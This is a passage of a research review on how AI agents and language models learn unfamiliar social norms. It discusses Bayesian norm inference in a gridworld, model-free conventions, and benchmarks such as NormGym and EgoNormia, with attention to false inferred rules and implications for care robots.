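The learner assumes that all the other agents know and follow one shared set of norms, with occasional lapses, while otherwise pursuing their own interests. It can therefore keep a single estimate for each norm and update it from every agent's behaviour, rather than work out separately which norms each agent believes in, when some of them might themselves be guessing. If one agent leaves an apple alone, it may not be hungry, but that explanation is less likely when three agents do the same.

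Tan and Ong had already proposed that people reason this way. In their tray experiment, models in which both a shared norm and personal desires affect behaviour correlated with people's judgements at 0.94 to 0.98. The correlation was 0.38 for a model with only a norm, but 0.94 for a model with only desires, so these results are weak evidence that people take norms into account. Better evidence is that participants, when asked directly, thought a norm would make someone more likely to return a tray, whether or not that person wanted to.

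The assumption allows for different duties in different roles, because a norm can state which role it applies to, but it doesn't allow for disagreement within a community. If half a household objects to eating in the lounge and half doesn't, the learner will look for a single answer, much like the program that was given five opinions about eating on the bus.

### Norms the learner can consider

Oldenburg and Tan call their framework a norm-augmented Markov game. In an ordinary Markov game, several agents choose actions at each step, the actions change the world, and each agent receives a reward. The new framework adds norms, each of which classifies an agent's history as compliant or not. Every agent has a degree of belief in each norm and loses points for breaking norms it believes in:

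adjusted reward = own reward − sum of (belief in each broken norm × cost of breaking it)

The two kinds of norm have different formats:

| Kind | Parts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | An action and a forbidden result | Don't move onto a square that holds an apple and belongs to someone else |
| Obligation | A trigger, a goal and a deadline | If you are a cleaner and the river is more than 30% dirty, clean it within 20 steps |

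The learner receives a list of 68 candidate rules, of which 31 are prohibitions and 37 are obligations. Many differ only in a number or a role. For example, 21 of them require one of the three roles to clean the river at one of seven levels of dirt. Others are pointless, such as a ban on moving while facing east.

### How an agent plans around norms

Prohibitions are fairly easy to plan around, because an agent can check at each step whether it is about to break one. It looks for apples as usual and subtracts a penalty for any violation. Obligations are harder, since the agent may have to start walking to the river long before the deadline. When an obligation's trigger occurs, the agent stops collecting apples and plans the most efficient way to reach the goal, still avoiding prohibited actions where it can. If several obligations are due, it deals with them in the order they arose.

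An agent that isn't sure which norms exist can follow every norm it considers at least 95% likely. Alternatively, it can draw a random set of norms every few steps, including each norm with the probability the agent assigns to it, and follow that set until the next draw. The second method lets the agent try out norms it doubts.

### From five uneaten apples to a rule

The learner uses the same planner to interpret its neighbours' behaviour. For each candidate norm, it calculates how a neighbour would probably act if that norm held, and compares this with what the neighbour does. It turns each action's value into a probability the same way the Brown group's robot does.

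Suppose a neighbour comes across an apple on someone else's land and can eat it or walk on. The following numbers are illustrative. Eating is worth 1 point more than walking on, so without a rule against theft the neighbour walks on with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e) = 0.27. If a rule subtracts 3 points for theft, eating is worth 2 points less, and the probability of walking on rises to 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. The learner initially gives each candidate rule a 5% probability. Each time it sees a neighbour walk on, it multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 0.88 ÷ 0.27, or about 3.3.

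| Apples left uneaten | Belief in the rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 5 | 95% |

Five observations are enough for the learner to adopt the rule. A theft would divide the odds by about six, undoing the effect of one or two observations.

The number of observations depends on how tempting the apple is and how much the learner expects its neighbours to mind breaking a rule:

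| Value of the apple | Cost of breaking the rule | Chance of walking on, without and with the rule | Observations needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 27% and 88% | 5 |
| 0 | 3 | 50% and 95% | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 27% and 50% | 10 |

Walking past an apple that nobody wants is weaker evidence of a rule, which fits Malle and colleagues' suggestion that norms often require people to give something up. The last row uses Oldenburg and Tan's listed penalty for breaking a rule. With that penalty, a rule only makes the neighbour indifferent between stealing and walking on, so honest behaviour is less informative.

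An exact calculation would compare all 2⁶⁸ (about 300 quintillion) possible combinations of norms. The learner instead updates each norm separately, as if it were the only one in force. This leaves just 68 numbers to update, but it causes some of the learner's mistakes.

### Four true norms and nine false ones

In the main test, a newcomer spent 300 steps among three experienced agents, one in each role. Oldenburg and Tan ran each condition 13 times and counted a norm as learned if the newcomer's belief in it reached 95%. The table shows the averages when all five norms were in force. The last two columns are estimates based on precision and recall.

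| Steps | Recall | Precision | True norms learned | False norms learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 57% | 43% | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 225 | 79% | 34% | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| 300 | 83% | 32% | 4.2 | 8.8 |

The learner found most of the real norms within 225 steps. After that, more watching mainly added false ones. In the last 75 steps, it gained an average of about one false norm and 0.2 real ones.

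With one norm in force, recall was 57% and precision was 6% after 300 steps. Precision was lower than 32% because there were fewer norms to find, while the number of false norms stayed about the same, at roughly nine. In both cases, precision was about four times what an agent would get by believing all 68 candidates, so the learner did gain information. The results don't show how many norms it would wrongly infer in a community that had none, because precision would be zero however many it inferred.

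Three-year-olds also infer rules that don't exist, but adults can correct them, whereas nobody in this simulation corrects anyone.

### Where the false norms come from

Some false norms come from regularities that nobody intended. For example, the learner inferred a ban on moving when the river is very dirty, which it seldom was because the others kept cleaning it. A learner that judged only the current step would gain no evidence from a situation that never arose. This learner plans ahead, so it may have interpreted the cleaning as a way to avoid getting stuck.

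Other false norms overlap with real ones. Suppose cleaners have to act when the river is 30% dirty, and the dirt reaches 36% before one of them gets there. The trip is then evidence for a duty to clean at 30% and also for a duty to clean at 35%. A learner that considered both norms together could infer that the first already explains the trip, much as Baxter did with the red pen. Oldenburg and Tan's learner updates its belief in each duty separately, so the trip makes it more confident in both.

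Not all of these mistakes matter. An agent that cleans the river whenever it is 30% dirty will behave no differently if it also believes it must clean at 35%. But a false norm that makes the agent stand still whenever the river is filthy would prevent it from walking over to clean it. Oldenburg and Tan don't report how many false norms were harmless, so counting norms instead of comparing plans may make the learner look worse than it behaved. Li and colleagues group their hidden norms into families of similar variants, which would make a good test of whether a learner can tell similar norms apart.

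The language models in Wynn and colleagues' tests made a related mistake when they copied irrelevant habits. The better a model followed the enforced norm, the more it copied the personal quirks of the two agents around it, such as writing everything in lower case. Methods designed to attend to sanctions reduced the copying but didn't stop it. Pooling evidence from both agents should help. If one writes in lower case and the other doesn't, a learner that looks for shared norms has evidence against a lower-case rule. It would still mistake a habit that both agents happened to share for a norm.

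### The duty to pay the cleaner

The learner had trouble learning the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, and its average belief in this norm was only 0.4 after 300 steps. A farmer had to chase a moving cleaner to hand over the apples, and often failed to catch up. The learner assumed that agents that knew of a duty would carry it out, so it treated each failure as evidence that the duty did not exist.

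The average may hide large differences between runs. If the learner was almost certain of the norm in five of the 13 runs and dismissed it in the other eight, the average would also be about 0.4. Either way, the learner needs to be able to recognise a failed attempt to follow a norm. A farmer who chases a cleaner across the grid and misses the deadline gives a fairly clear sign of trying to pay. Oldenburg and Tan recommend that future learners distinguish such failures from the absence of a norm.

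### What the community gains

Agents collected more apples in total with all five norms in force than with none. Fields dried out quickly without the norms, but only a small share dried out with them. Cleaning helped a great deal because it kept apples growing for everyone. The ban on picking from sparse orchards had less effect because agents had to give up apples now to save them for later.

The agents comply because their designers gave them an aversion to breaking norms. The experiments therefore test how agents learn the norms, but not why a selfish agent would follow them. A sanction shows that a norm exists and also gives agents a reason to comply. Oldenburg and Tan leave sanctions for later work but note that their framework could separate these two effects.

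### Passing norms to the next generation

A community keeps its norms only if newcomers learn them before the experienced members leave. Oldenburg and Tan tested this with six agents, two in each role. Three of the six knew the norms at the start. When an agent reached the end of its lifespan, a new one with the same role replaced it, starting with a 5% belief in every norm.

The group kept the ban on eating too many apples even when agents lived for only 50 steps. However, it forgot obligations even with lifespans of 600 steps, twice as long as the newcomer in the first test had needed to learn most norms.

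This is partly because a new agent could learn the ban from all five others, but a duty only from the one other agent in its role. Agents also drew a new set of norms every ten steps and abandoned a duty halfway if it dropped out of the set, which probably made things worse. Suppose an agent is 80% sure of a duty that takes three draws to complete. It will finish only 0.8³, or 51%, of the time. Its successor sees it give up about half the time, becomes less sure of the duty than its predecessor was, and completes it even less often.

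An agent that followed every norm above a threshold wouldn't give up in this way, but the experiment didn't include such agents, so it is hard to tell how much of the forgetting comes from obligations themselves and how much from the random draws. A care robot should at least finish a task it has started.

The agents also had no way to talk to each other. A large experiment with people suggests that talking helps groups to keep complicated norms. Yu and Thompson (2026), in *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, had 674 pairs choose spaces in a virtual car park. Partners chose at the same time, paid a penalty if they picked the same space, and got a discount if they picked different spaces of the same colour. Each participant first learned a norm that earlier players had invented, such as taking turns to have the cheaper space. Some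 pairs could chat halfway through. The table shows how many pairs still used a norm they had been taught:

| | Could chat | Could not chat |
|---|---|---|
| Both partners had learned the same norm | 59% | 24% |
| The partners had learned different norms | 52% | 11% |

Pairs with different norms and no chat sometimes invented a simpler norm instead. The simpler norms usually dropped the turn-taking, so one partner always got the better space. These results aren't directly comparable with the simulation, because participants read a description of their norm and had to pass a test on it. They had to coordinate, while the simulated agents had to infer the norm. Still, if a farmer could tell its successor "You have to pay the cleaner", the successor could learn the rule without a long wait for a successful payment.

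### Norms that nobody started with

In another experiment, three agents began with no established norms and the usual 5% belief in each of the 68 candidates. Each agent drew norms at random according to these beliefs, so it began by following an average of 3.4 norms (68 × 0.05). The other agents saw this behaviour, became slightly more confident that the norms existed, and followed them more often.

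Agents came to agree on some norms within 300 steps, without anyone enforcing them. Oldenburg and Tan show this by comparing two averages of the agents' beliefs. If two agents are 99% sure of a norm and the third is 1% sure, the ordinary average is 66%, but the geometric mean (the cube root of the three beliefs multiplied together) is only 21%. A high geometric mean therefore requires everyone to believe in the norm. It rose sharply during the runs, partly because the graph includes only norms that ended above 95%.

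Only some of the norms were useful. In eight of the 13 runs, the agents agreed that egalitarians should clean the river when it was 30% dirty, which is useful. But they agreed equally often not to move when it was more than 55% dirty, and in six runs they agreed not to move while facing east. An aversion to breaking norms keeps such rules going, because an agent that believes in one would rather obey it than test whether other agents care. Oldenburg and Tan expect agents to settle on better norms if they consider which ones are worth following.

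### 300 steps against 50 million

Oldenburg and Tan report that their learner needs orders of magnitude less experience than model-free agents, which only track how well actions have worked in the past and gradually adjust their behavior. Their learner is model-based, meaning that it predicts the consequences of its actions.

*Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which 24 agents plant and eat berries in up to five colours. Most groups of agents have a favourite colour that other groups don't share, but berries ripen faster when more of them are the same colour, so everyone gains by agreeing on one. The agents learned by trial and error, with 10 million steps in a standard run. In a longer run, agents that preferred blue or yellow berries came to plant red ones, the favourite of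 the largest group.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested their agents, which train classifiers on sanctions, in a similar game. The agents could zap each other with a beam, and an extra reward encouraged them to punish what the others punished. The researchers froze the classifiers after 50 million steps and continued training the agents to about 450 million. When the researchers let the classifiers keep learning, the group's rewards rose early but then fell, possibly because the classifiers, like sanction mining, forget a norm once everyone obeys it. Freezing prevents this but also stops the classifiers from learning new norms.

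These agents could also end up with poor norms. If they happened to plant many blue berries early on and punished those who planted nothing, the group could settle on blue, even though every agent preferred red or green.

50 million steps is over 160,000 times as many as 300. But Oldenburg and Tan took the model-free figures from other studies rather than running a model-free agent in their own world. The tasks also differed greatly. The model-free agents had to learn how to move, eat and plant, and also create a convention. The Bayesian newcomer only had to identify norms that three experts were already following.

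It also started with much more knowledge. Its designers gave it the 68 candidates, a model of how the world works and the rewards others were seeking, and it could see everything everyone did. The model-free agents saw only part of their world and weren't given the rules of the game. A fairer comparison would first train a model-free agent until it has mastered the world, then move it to a community with different norms and count only the steps it needs to adapt. The model-free agent might still be slower, but probably by much less.

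Counting steps also leaves out computing time. The Bayesian learner has to work out how its neighbours would act under each candidate norm, which takes longer as the list of norms grows. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge this and suggest combining the two approaches, for example by using a fast learned model to pick out likely norms for the slower Bayesian learner to check.

### Replacing the list of candidates

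The list of candidate norms is the hardest of these advantages to provide in a real home. The 68 candidates include no norm about television channels, so the learner could watch the care home's residents for a year without learning the one they follow. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a language model could supply the starting probabilities for norms written in ordinary language.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes a method called ROTE that does something similar for behaviour in general. A language model takes observations of an agent and writes several short programs that might explain the agent's actions, and the method weighs these programs with Bayes' rule. Each program predicts one action at every step. The method gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε, a small allowance for error, equally among the other actions. With five possible actions and ε = 0.1,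 each step that one program predicts correctly and another doesn't raises the first program's probability relative to the second's by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.025, or 36. Researchers don't have to list the programs beforehand, but the language model still has to write a good one.

ROTE puts an agent's habits and the conventions it follows into a single program, so it can predict that a resident will sit in the chair by the window after lunch, but not whether anyone would object if a visitor took it.

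## Language-model agents as newcomers in a community with unknown rules

A language model doesn't need a list of candidate norms, because it can put almost any rule into words. But its training text describes most familiar norms, so a model that behaves well in a library may just be repeating what people have written about libraries. To test whether a model can learn norms as a newcomer does, researchers need a community whose rules can't have appeared in that text.

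### What models already know

Language models predict familiar social norms very well. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from 555 Americans of how appropriate 37 behaviours are in 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. About 40 people rated each combination from 0 to 9, and language models then predicted the average ratings. GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than any participant, and GPT-5 came closer than 97.8% of them.

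The comparison favours the models somewhat, because the participants gave their own opinions while the models predicted the average. Someone who sees nothing wrong with crying on a bus, but knows that most people do, counts as inaccurate. GPT-4.5 also made some odd mistakes, such as predicting 2.7 for reading in church, which people rated 6.4. Still, a robot with such a model would need little teaching about buses, though it could not predict a local rule, such as everybody leaving one particular café by the left door.

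An agent can know a norm and still not follow it, as the NormAct test described earlier showed. When the three models controlling its simulated robot weren't told the rule, they never washed the dishes they had used or put shared objects back, although they reached their goals in over 60% of those trials. When Zhao and colleagues stated the rule, the models washed the dishes 42.7% of the time and put the objects back 50.0% of the time.

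Zhao and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. The models overlooked the relevant norm in 47.3% of all trials without a hint and in 12.5% when the rule was stated. However, cases where they gave up the goal to follow the norm, or broke the norm to reach the goal, rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. A small model trained to write reminders from the robot's camera image raised Gemini 3 Pro's compliance from 21.6% to 50.2%, so a person doesn't always have to write the reminders.

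*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on familiar norms with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the model has to weigh helping against staying safe. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right reason on 53.7% of questions, while people did so on 92.4%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better.

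EgoNormia's answer key may also account for some of the gap. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that people often disagreed with the benchmark's preferred answers, one of which prioritized tidying up afterward over immediate safety around a lawnmower. The team asked 12 newer models to propose their own actions and justify them from the video. The models often suggested sensible actions but had trouble linking them to the right reasons.

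All these tests measure how well a model applies norms it could have learned in training. A reminder can help because the model has something to recall, whereas a newcomer to a community with unfamiliar rules has to work them out first.

### Fifty arbitrary norms

Li and colleagues made up 50 norms for NormGym so that models would have to learn them on the spot. The newcomer enters a grid world laid out as a café, a bank, a library or one of seven other places. It shares the space with other agents in orange, green or blue shirts, which mark three social groups. Each community has one norm, from one of four families:

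| Family | Number of norms | What the norm governs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Where an agent may go | Everyone must leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | How or when an agent may act | Move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | How agents line up | The queue goes one step to the right, then straight back from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | Who gets a shared resource | Orange shirts sit top left, green bottom left and blue bottom right |

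Agents are physically able to break norms. If one leaves by the wrong door, a red cross visible to everyone marks it for one step.

The newcomer has its own task, such as going to the counter and then leaving. It earns 10 points for reaching each of its two goals, and loses 0.1 for each step, 5 for a collision and 20 for breaking the norm. It is told in its instructions that a social norm may apply, but not what the norm is.

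The learning phase lasts 200 steps and always takes place in the café. At each step, the model receives an image and a short text, then chooses whether to move or wait. It also records its best guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess. If it finishes its errand, it starts another and keeps its memory. Most of the other agents are simple planning programs that are given the norm. One isn't, so the newcomer has a chance to see another agent get sanctioned.

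The model then takes the test using its last written guess, which it can't revise. It makes three new visits to the café and three to a place it has never seen, each with a new starting point and new goals. The researchers arrange every visit so that the shortest route breaks the norm. If the bottom door is forbidden, for example, they give the model a seat near that door. A visit counts as a joint success only if the model reaches both goals without breaking the norm. The model therefore can't score well by standing still, and a planner that ignores the norm scores zero.

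### How well the models did

The table gives joint success in percent. The first five columns of figures are for the café.

| Agent | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | All norms, new places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
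| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so about 47 of the 56 points it had lost in the café came from not knowing the norm. The other nine came from other problems, such as failing to follow it. Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals, so not knowing the norm was probably its problem too, but the researchers didn't test it with the norm stated.

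Four small open models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café. These scores are weak evidence of how the models learn norms, because even the best of the four completed only half of its goals.

Opus 5 lost only four points in new places, which suggests that it had learned rules it could use outside the café. Each overall score is based on 150 visits, so the drop amounts to six visits. But each model had only 50 learning phases, one for each norm, and a model that misunderstood a norm repeated the mistake in all six visits that tested that norm. Small differences between scores could therefore easily be luck. The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is larger, at 17 visits, and comes from the queueing norms, although GPT-5.6 Sol did better on allocation.

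The best human performance, 88.0%, is based on only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people attempted two norms each from a set of 25, which makes about four attempts per norm. Li and colleagues kept only the best because they wanted to check that people could solve the tasks. If every attempt had a 41% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 88% of the time. The average participant might therefore have done worse than Opus 5, but we can't tell from the published figures.

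Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since these tests. No NormGym scores for them seem to be available yet, so the 55.3% figure may be out of date.

### What changes a model's mind

Written guesses let researchers follow the learning step by step. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each of the 70,000 guesses with the true norm and scored it from 1 to 7. Thirty people checked 300 of these scores and agreed with about 70% of them.

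The stronger models improved quickly during the first 50 steps but barely after that, even though they kept breaking the norm and being penalised. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on that and their own mistakes.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol decided by step 40 that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves and nobody was penalised. The model kept its guess until step 96, when it received a penalty itself.

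Every violation in NormGym brings a sanction, so a single unpunished move disproved that guess. Nobody had told the model that sanctions were so reliable. But after 173 unpunished moves, even a Bayesian observer that expected only one violation in ten to be punished would have divided the odds of such a rule by about 80 million, if it treated the moves as independent.

Part of the general pattern may come from how the model received the evidence. When the newcomer breaks the norm, the prompt includes this in text, and the model's memory keeps up to five such incidents after they drop out of its record of the last ten steps. When somebody else breaks the norm, the only sign is a red cross in the current image. The model doesn't see that image again, so it has to notice the cross at once and record it in its own notes. Shirt colours also appear only in the image, while positions are in the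 text. GPT-5.6 Sol had to combine the colours and positions to see that the 173 moves contradicted its guess.

A perfect learner might also show some of the same pattern. A model that is trying to comply gets penalised only when its guess about the rules is wrong or incomplete, or when it makes a slip, so its own violations usually give it a reason to revise that guess. Another agent's violation may only confirm it. Compliant moves are so common that each one should change a good guess only slightly, even if hundreds of them together are strong evidence.

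A fairer test would describe everyone's sanctions in the same words, keep them all in the model's memory, and compare violations that contradict its current guess about the rules equally clearly. If models still learned mainly from their own mistakes, the problem would lie in how they reason about other agents. The cause matters for a care robot because developers can fix a prompt quickly.

### Extra rules in the final guesses

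At the end of the learning phase, the models' guesses often included rules that didn't exist. Of the separate rules in Opus 5's final guesses, 43% were spurious, and another 29% only repeated general instructions, such as avoiding collisions. For one queueing norm, its guess correctly described how to join the line and move forward, but added a compulsory exit route and several forbidden areas. GPT-5.6 Sol listed fewer rules, and 34% of them were at least partly correct.

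Oldenburg and Tan's learner also inferred false norms, but only ones on its list of candidates. Opus 5 had no such list, so it could invent any restriction it could describe.

The joint score does little to penalize an agent for believing in rules that don't exist. An agent that avoids a harmless corner of the café can still reach both goals without a violation. A false rule may even help if it happens to keep the agent away from something forbidden. False rules would be more of a problem in a care home, where a robot that wrongly believed it had to stay out of the dining room couldn't help at lunchtime. Counting the permitted actions a model avoids would show how much these false beliefs limit it.

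### Norms and habits

An agent might also do well by copying its neighbours without working out what the norm is. Li and colleagues tested for this with eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score. They gave all the neighbours an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as using the same exit or pausing after every step. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight norms and never named the habit as the norm. It did worse on the other two, both about forbidden doors. On one of them, it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and giving way.

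This is encouraging, but the researchers had picked norms the model already handled perfectly. The score also can't detect all copying. A newcomer that pauses after every step arrives later but can still succeed.

Wynn and colleagues found much more copying in a text-based test. A newcomer discusses exam questions with two other agents, which share their reasoning only if the newcomer follows a hidden rule, such as beginning each message with the invented word "gramblix". Otherwise, they answer "No response." The test has 48 such rules.

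A newcomer that only kept a record of the last ten debates rarely followed the rule, even when it ran on a leading model. It did better when a separate model edited its messages. The method that worked best on average gave this editor examples of the other agents' messages and told it to make the newcomer's messages consistent with them. The edited messages followed the rule about 61% of the time.

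That method uses only compliant behaviour, the kind of evidence that hardly changed the models' guesses in the café. Language models can evidently learn from compliant examples when the examples are text and the task is to match them. But they also copy personal quirks, as described earlier. When the quirks were long-winded, such as opening with a sonnet, and messages were limited to 200 words, the strongest editing model followed the real rule less than half as often.

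Asking the editor to state the rule before applying it should make the editor more selective. With this approach, Gemma 4 31B, the largest of three models that Wynn and colleagues compared, followed the rule 63% of the time. GPT-5 Nano followed it 12% of the time and Qwen3 8B 6%, probably because a mistake in the stated rule spoils every message that follows. Stating the rule makes it easier for people to check, but a weak model may do better without this step.

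Using made-up words doesn't remove every effect of training. With the simple matching method, Qwen3 8B followed a rule to begin its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the same rule for "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time. All the models had difficulty with rules about exact counts, averaging 17% on them, compared with 61% on rules that only required inserting a symbol or a phrase. A low score can therefore mean that a model has identified the rule but is bad at counting words.

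Models also seem to favour other people's actions when the norms are familiar. *EgoGapBench* (2026) reports a pilot that added one more answer, an action visible in the video, to each of 543 EgoNormia questions. Models often chose it and their accuracy fell, whereas adding a random action had no such effect. An action that is appropriate for someone in the video may be wrong for the person holding the camera.

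### Does practice help?

Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They trained it separately for each family, so a model that had practised with some door rules, for example, then met door rules it hadn't seen. They compared four kinds of practice:

| Practice | Joint success on unseen norms | Goals completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 23.5% |
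| Pick the norm from a list | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Choose a permitted action | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Choose actions and judge others' moves | 13.7% | 44.1% |

The combination worked best, but its 13.7% success rate represents only seven of 51 visits. The trained model also completed nearly twice as many goals as the untrained one, so some of the gain may come from finding its way around better.

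Practice in judging other agents' moves raised the model's accuracy at this task on unseen norms from 53.4%, which is close to guessing, to 79.9%. Yet its written guesses in the café still hardly changed after it saw what others did. It could use a history of moves and sanctions to answer a direct question, but it didn't use the same kind of evidence to revise its own idea of the norm. Larger models might transfer more from such practice, but nobody seems to have tried this yet.

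The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train neural networks that had no language or prior knowledge. They trained a separate network on each norm for one million steps, 5,000 times as many as the language models had. The better of two designs achieved 12.7% joint success in the café and 2.0% in new places.

Without penalties for violations and collisions, one of these network designs completed every goal in the café but usually broke the norm on the way. With penalties, both designs learned to wait on about 55% of steps, and in roughly a fifth of visits they waited the whole time. They had learned that moving could lead to a penalty, but usually not which moves to avoid.

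Opus 5 took only 200 steps, far fewer than the networks, but like Oldenburg and Tan's learner, it started with far more knowledge. It already knew what doors, seats and queues are, while the networks had to learn even how to reach a chair.

### A simple community

In most respects the café is an easier place to learn than a care home. It has one fixed norm, and every violation brings an immediate, public and unambiguous sanction, a red cross. The neighbours follow scripts, so they never disagree about the norm, make exceptions for friends or punish someone out of spite. The low scores are more worrying because the evidence was so clear.

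The arbitrary norms are harder to learn in one way, because a newcomer can't infer them from their purpose. Someone new to a care home can guess that residents don't want anyone to change the channel in the middle of a film, but couldn't guess a ban on moving during odd-numbered turns. A language model might therefore learn sensible local rules faster than it learned these arbitrary ones, although it might also assume a sensible rule where the residents have a strange one.

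NormGym also doesn't count violations during the learning phase, so a model can offend people for 200 steps, work out the norm from its penalties and still get a perfect score. This matters because the models seemed to learn mostly from their own violations, and a care home would want a robot that learned by watching. Reporting how many violations each model committed before it found the norm would distinguish models that learn by watching from those that learn by breaking the norm. Testing models after 20, 50 and 100 steps would also help distinguish them, and would give a better idea of how few observations they need.

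Running a Bayesian learner in the same café, with the 50 norms as its candidates, would also help show how soon the evidence is enough to identify each norm. The learner would have the unfair advantage of a complete list. Still, if it needed 30 steps to identify a queueing rule that Opus 5 still had wrong after 200, the fault would lie with the model. If some norms remained ambiguous even for the Bayesian learner, no model could be expected to get them all right.
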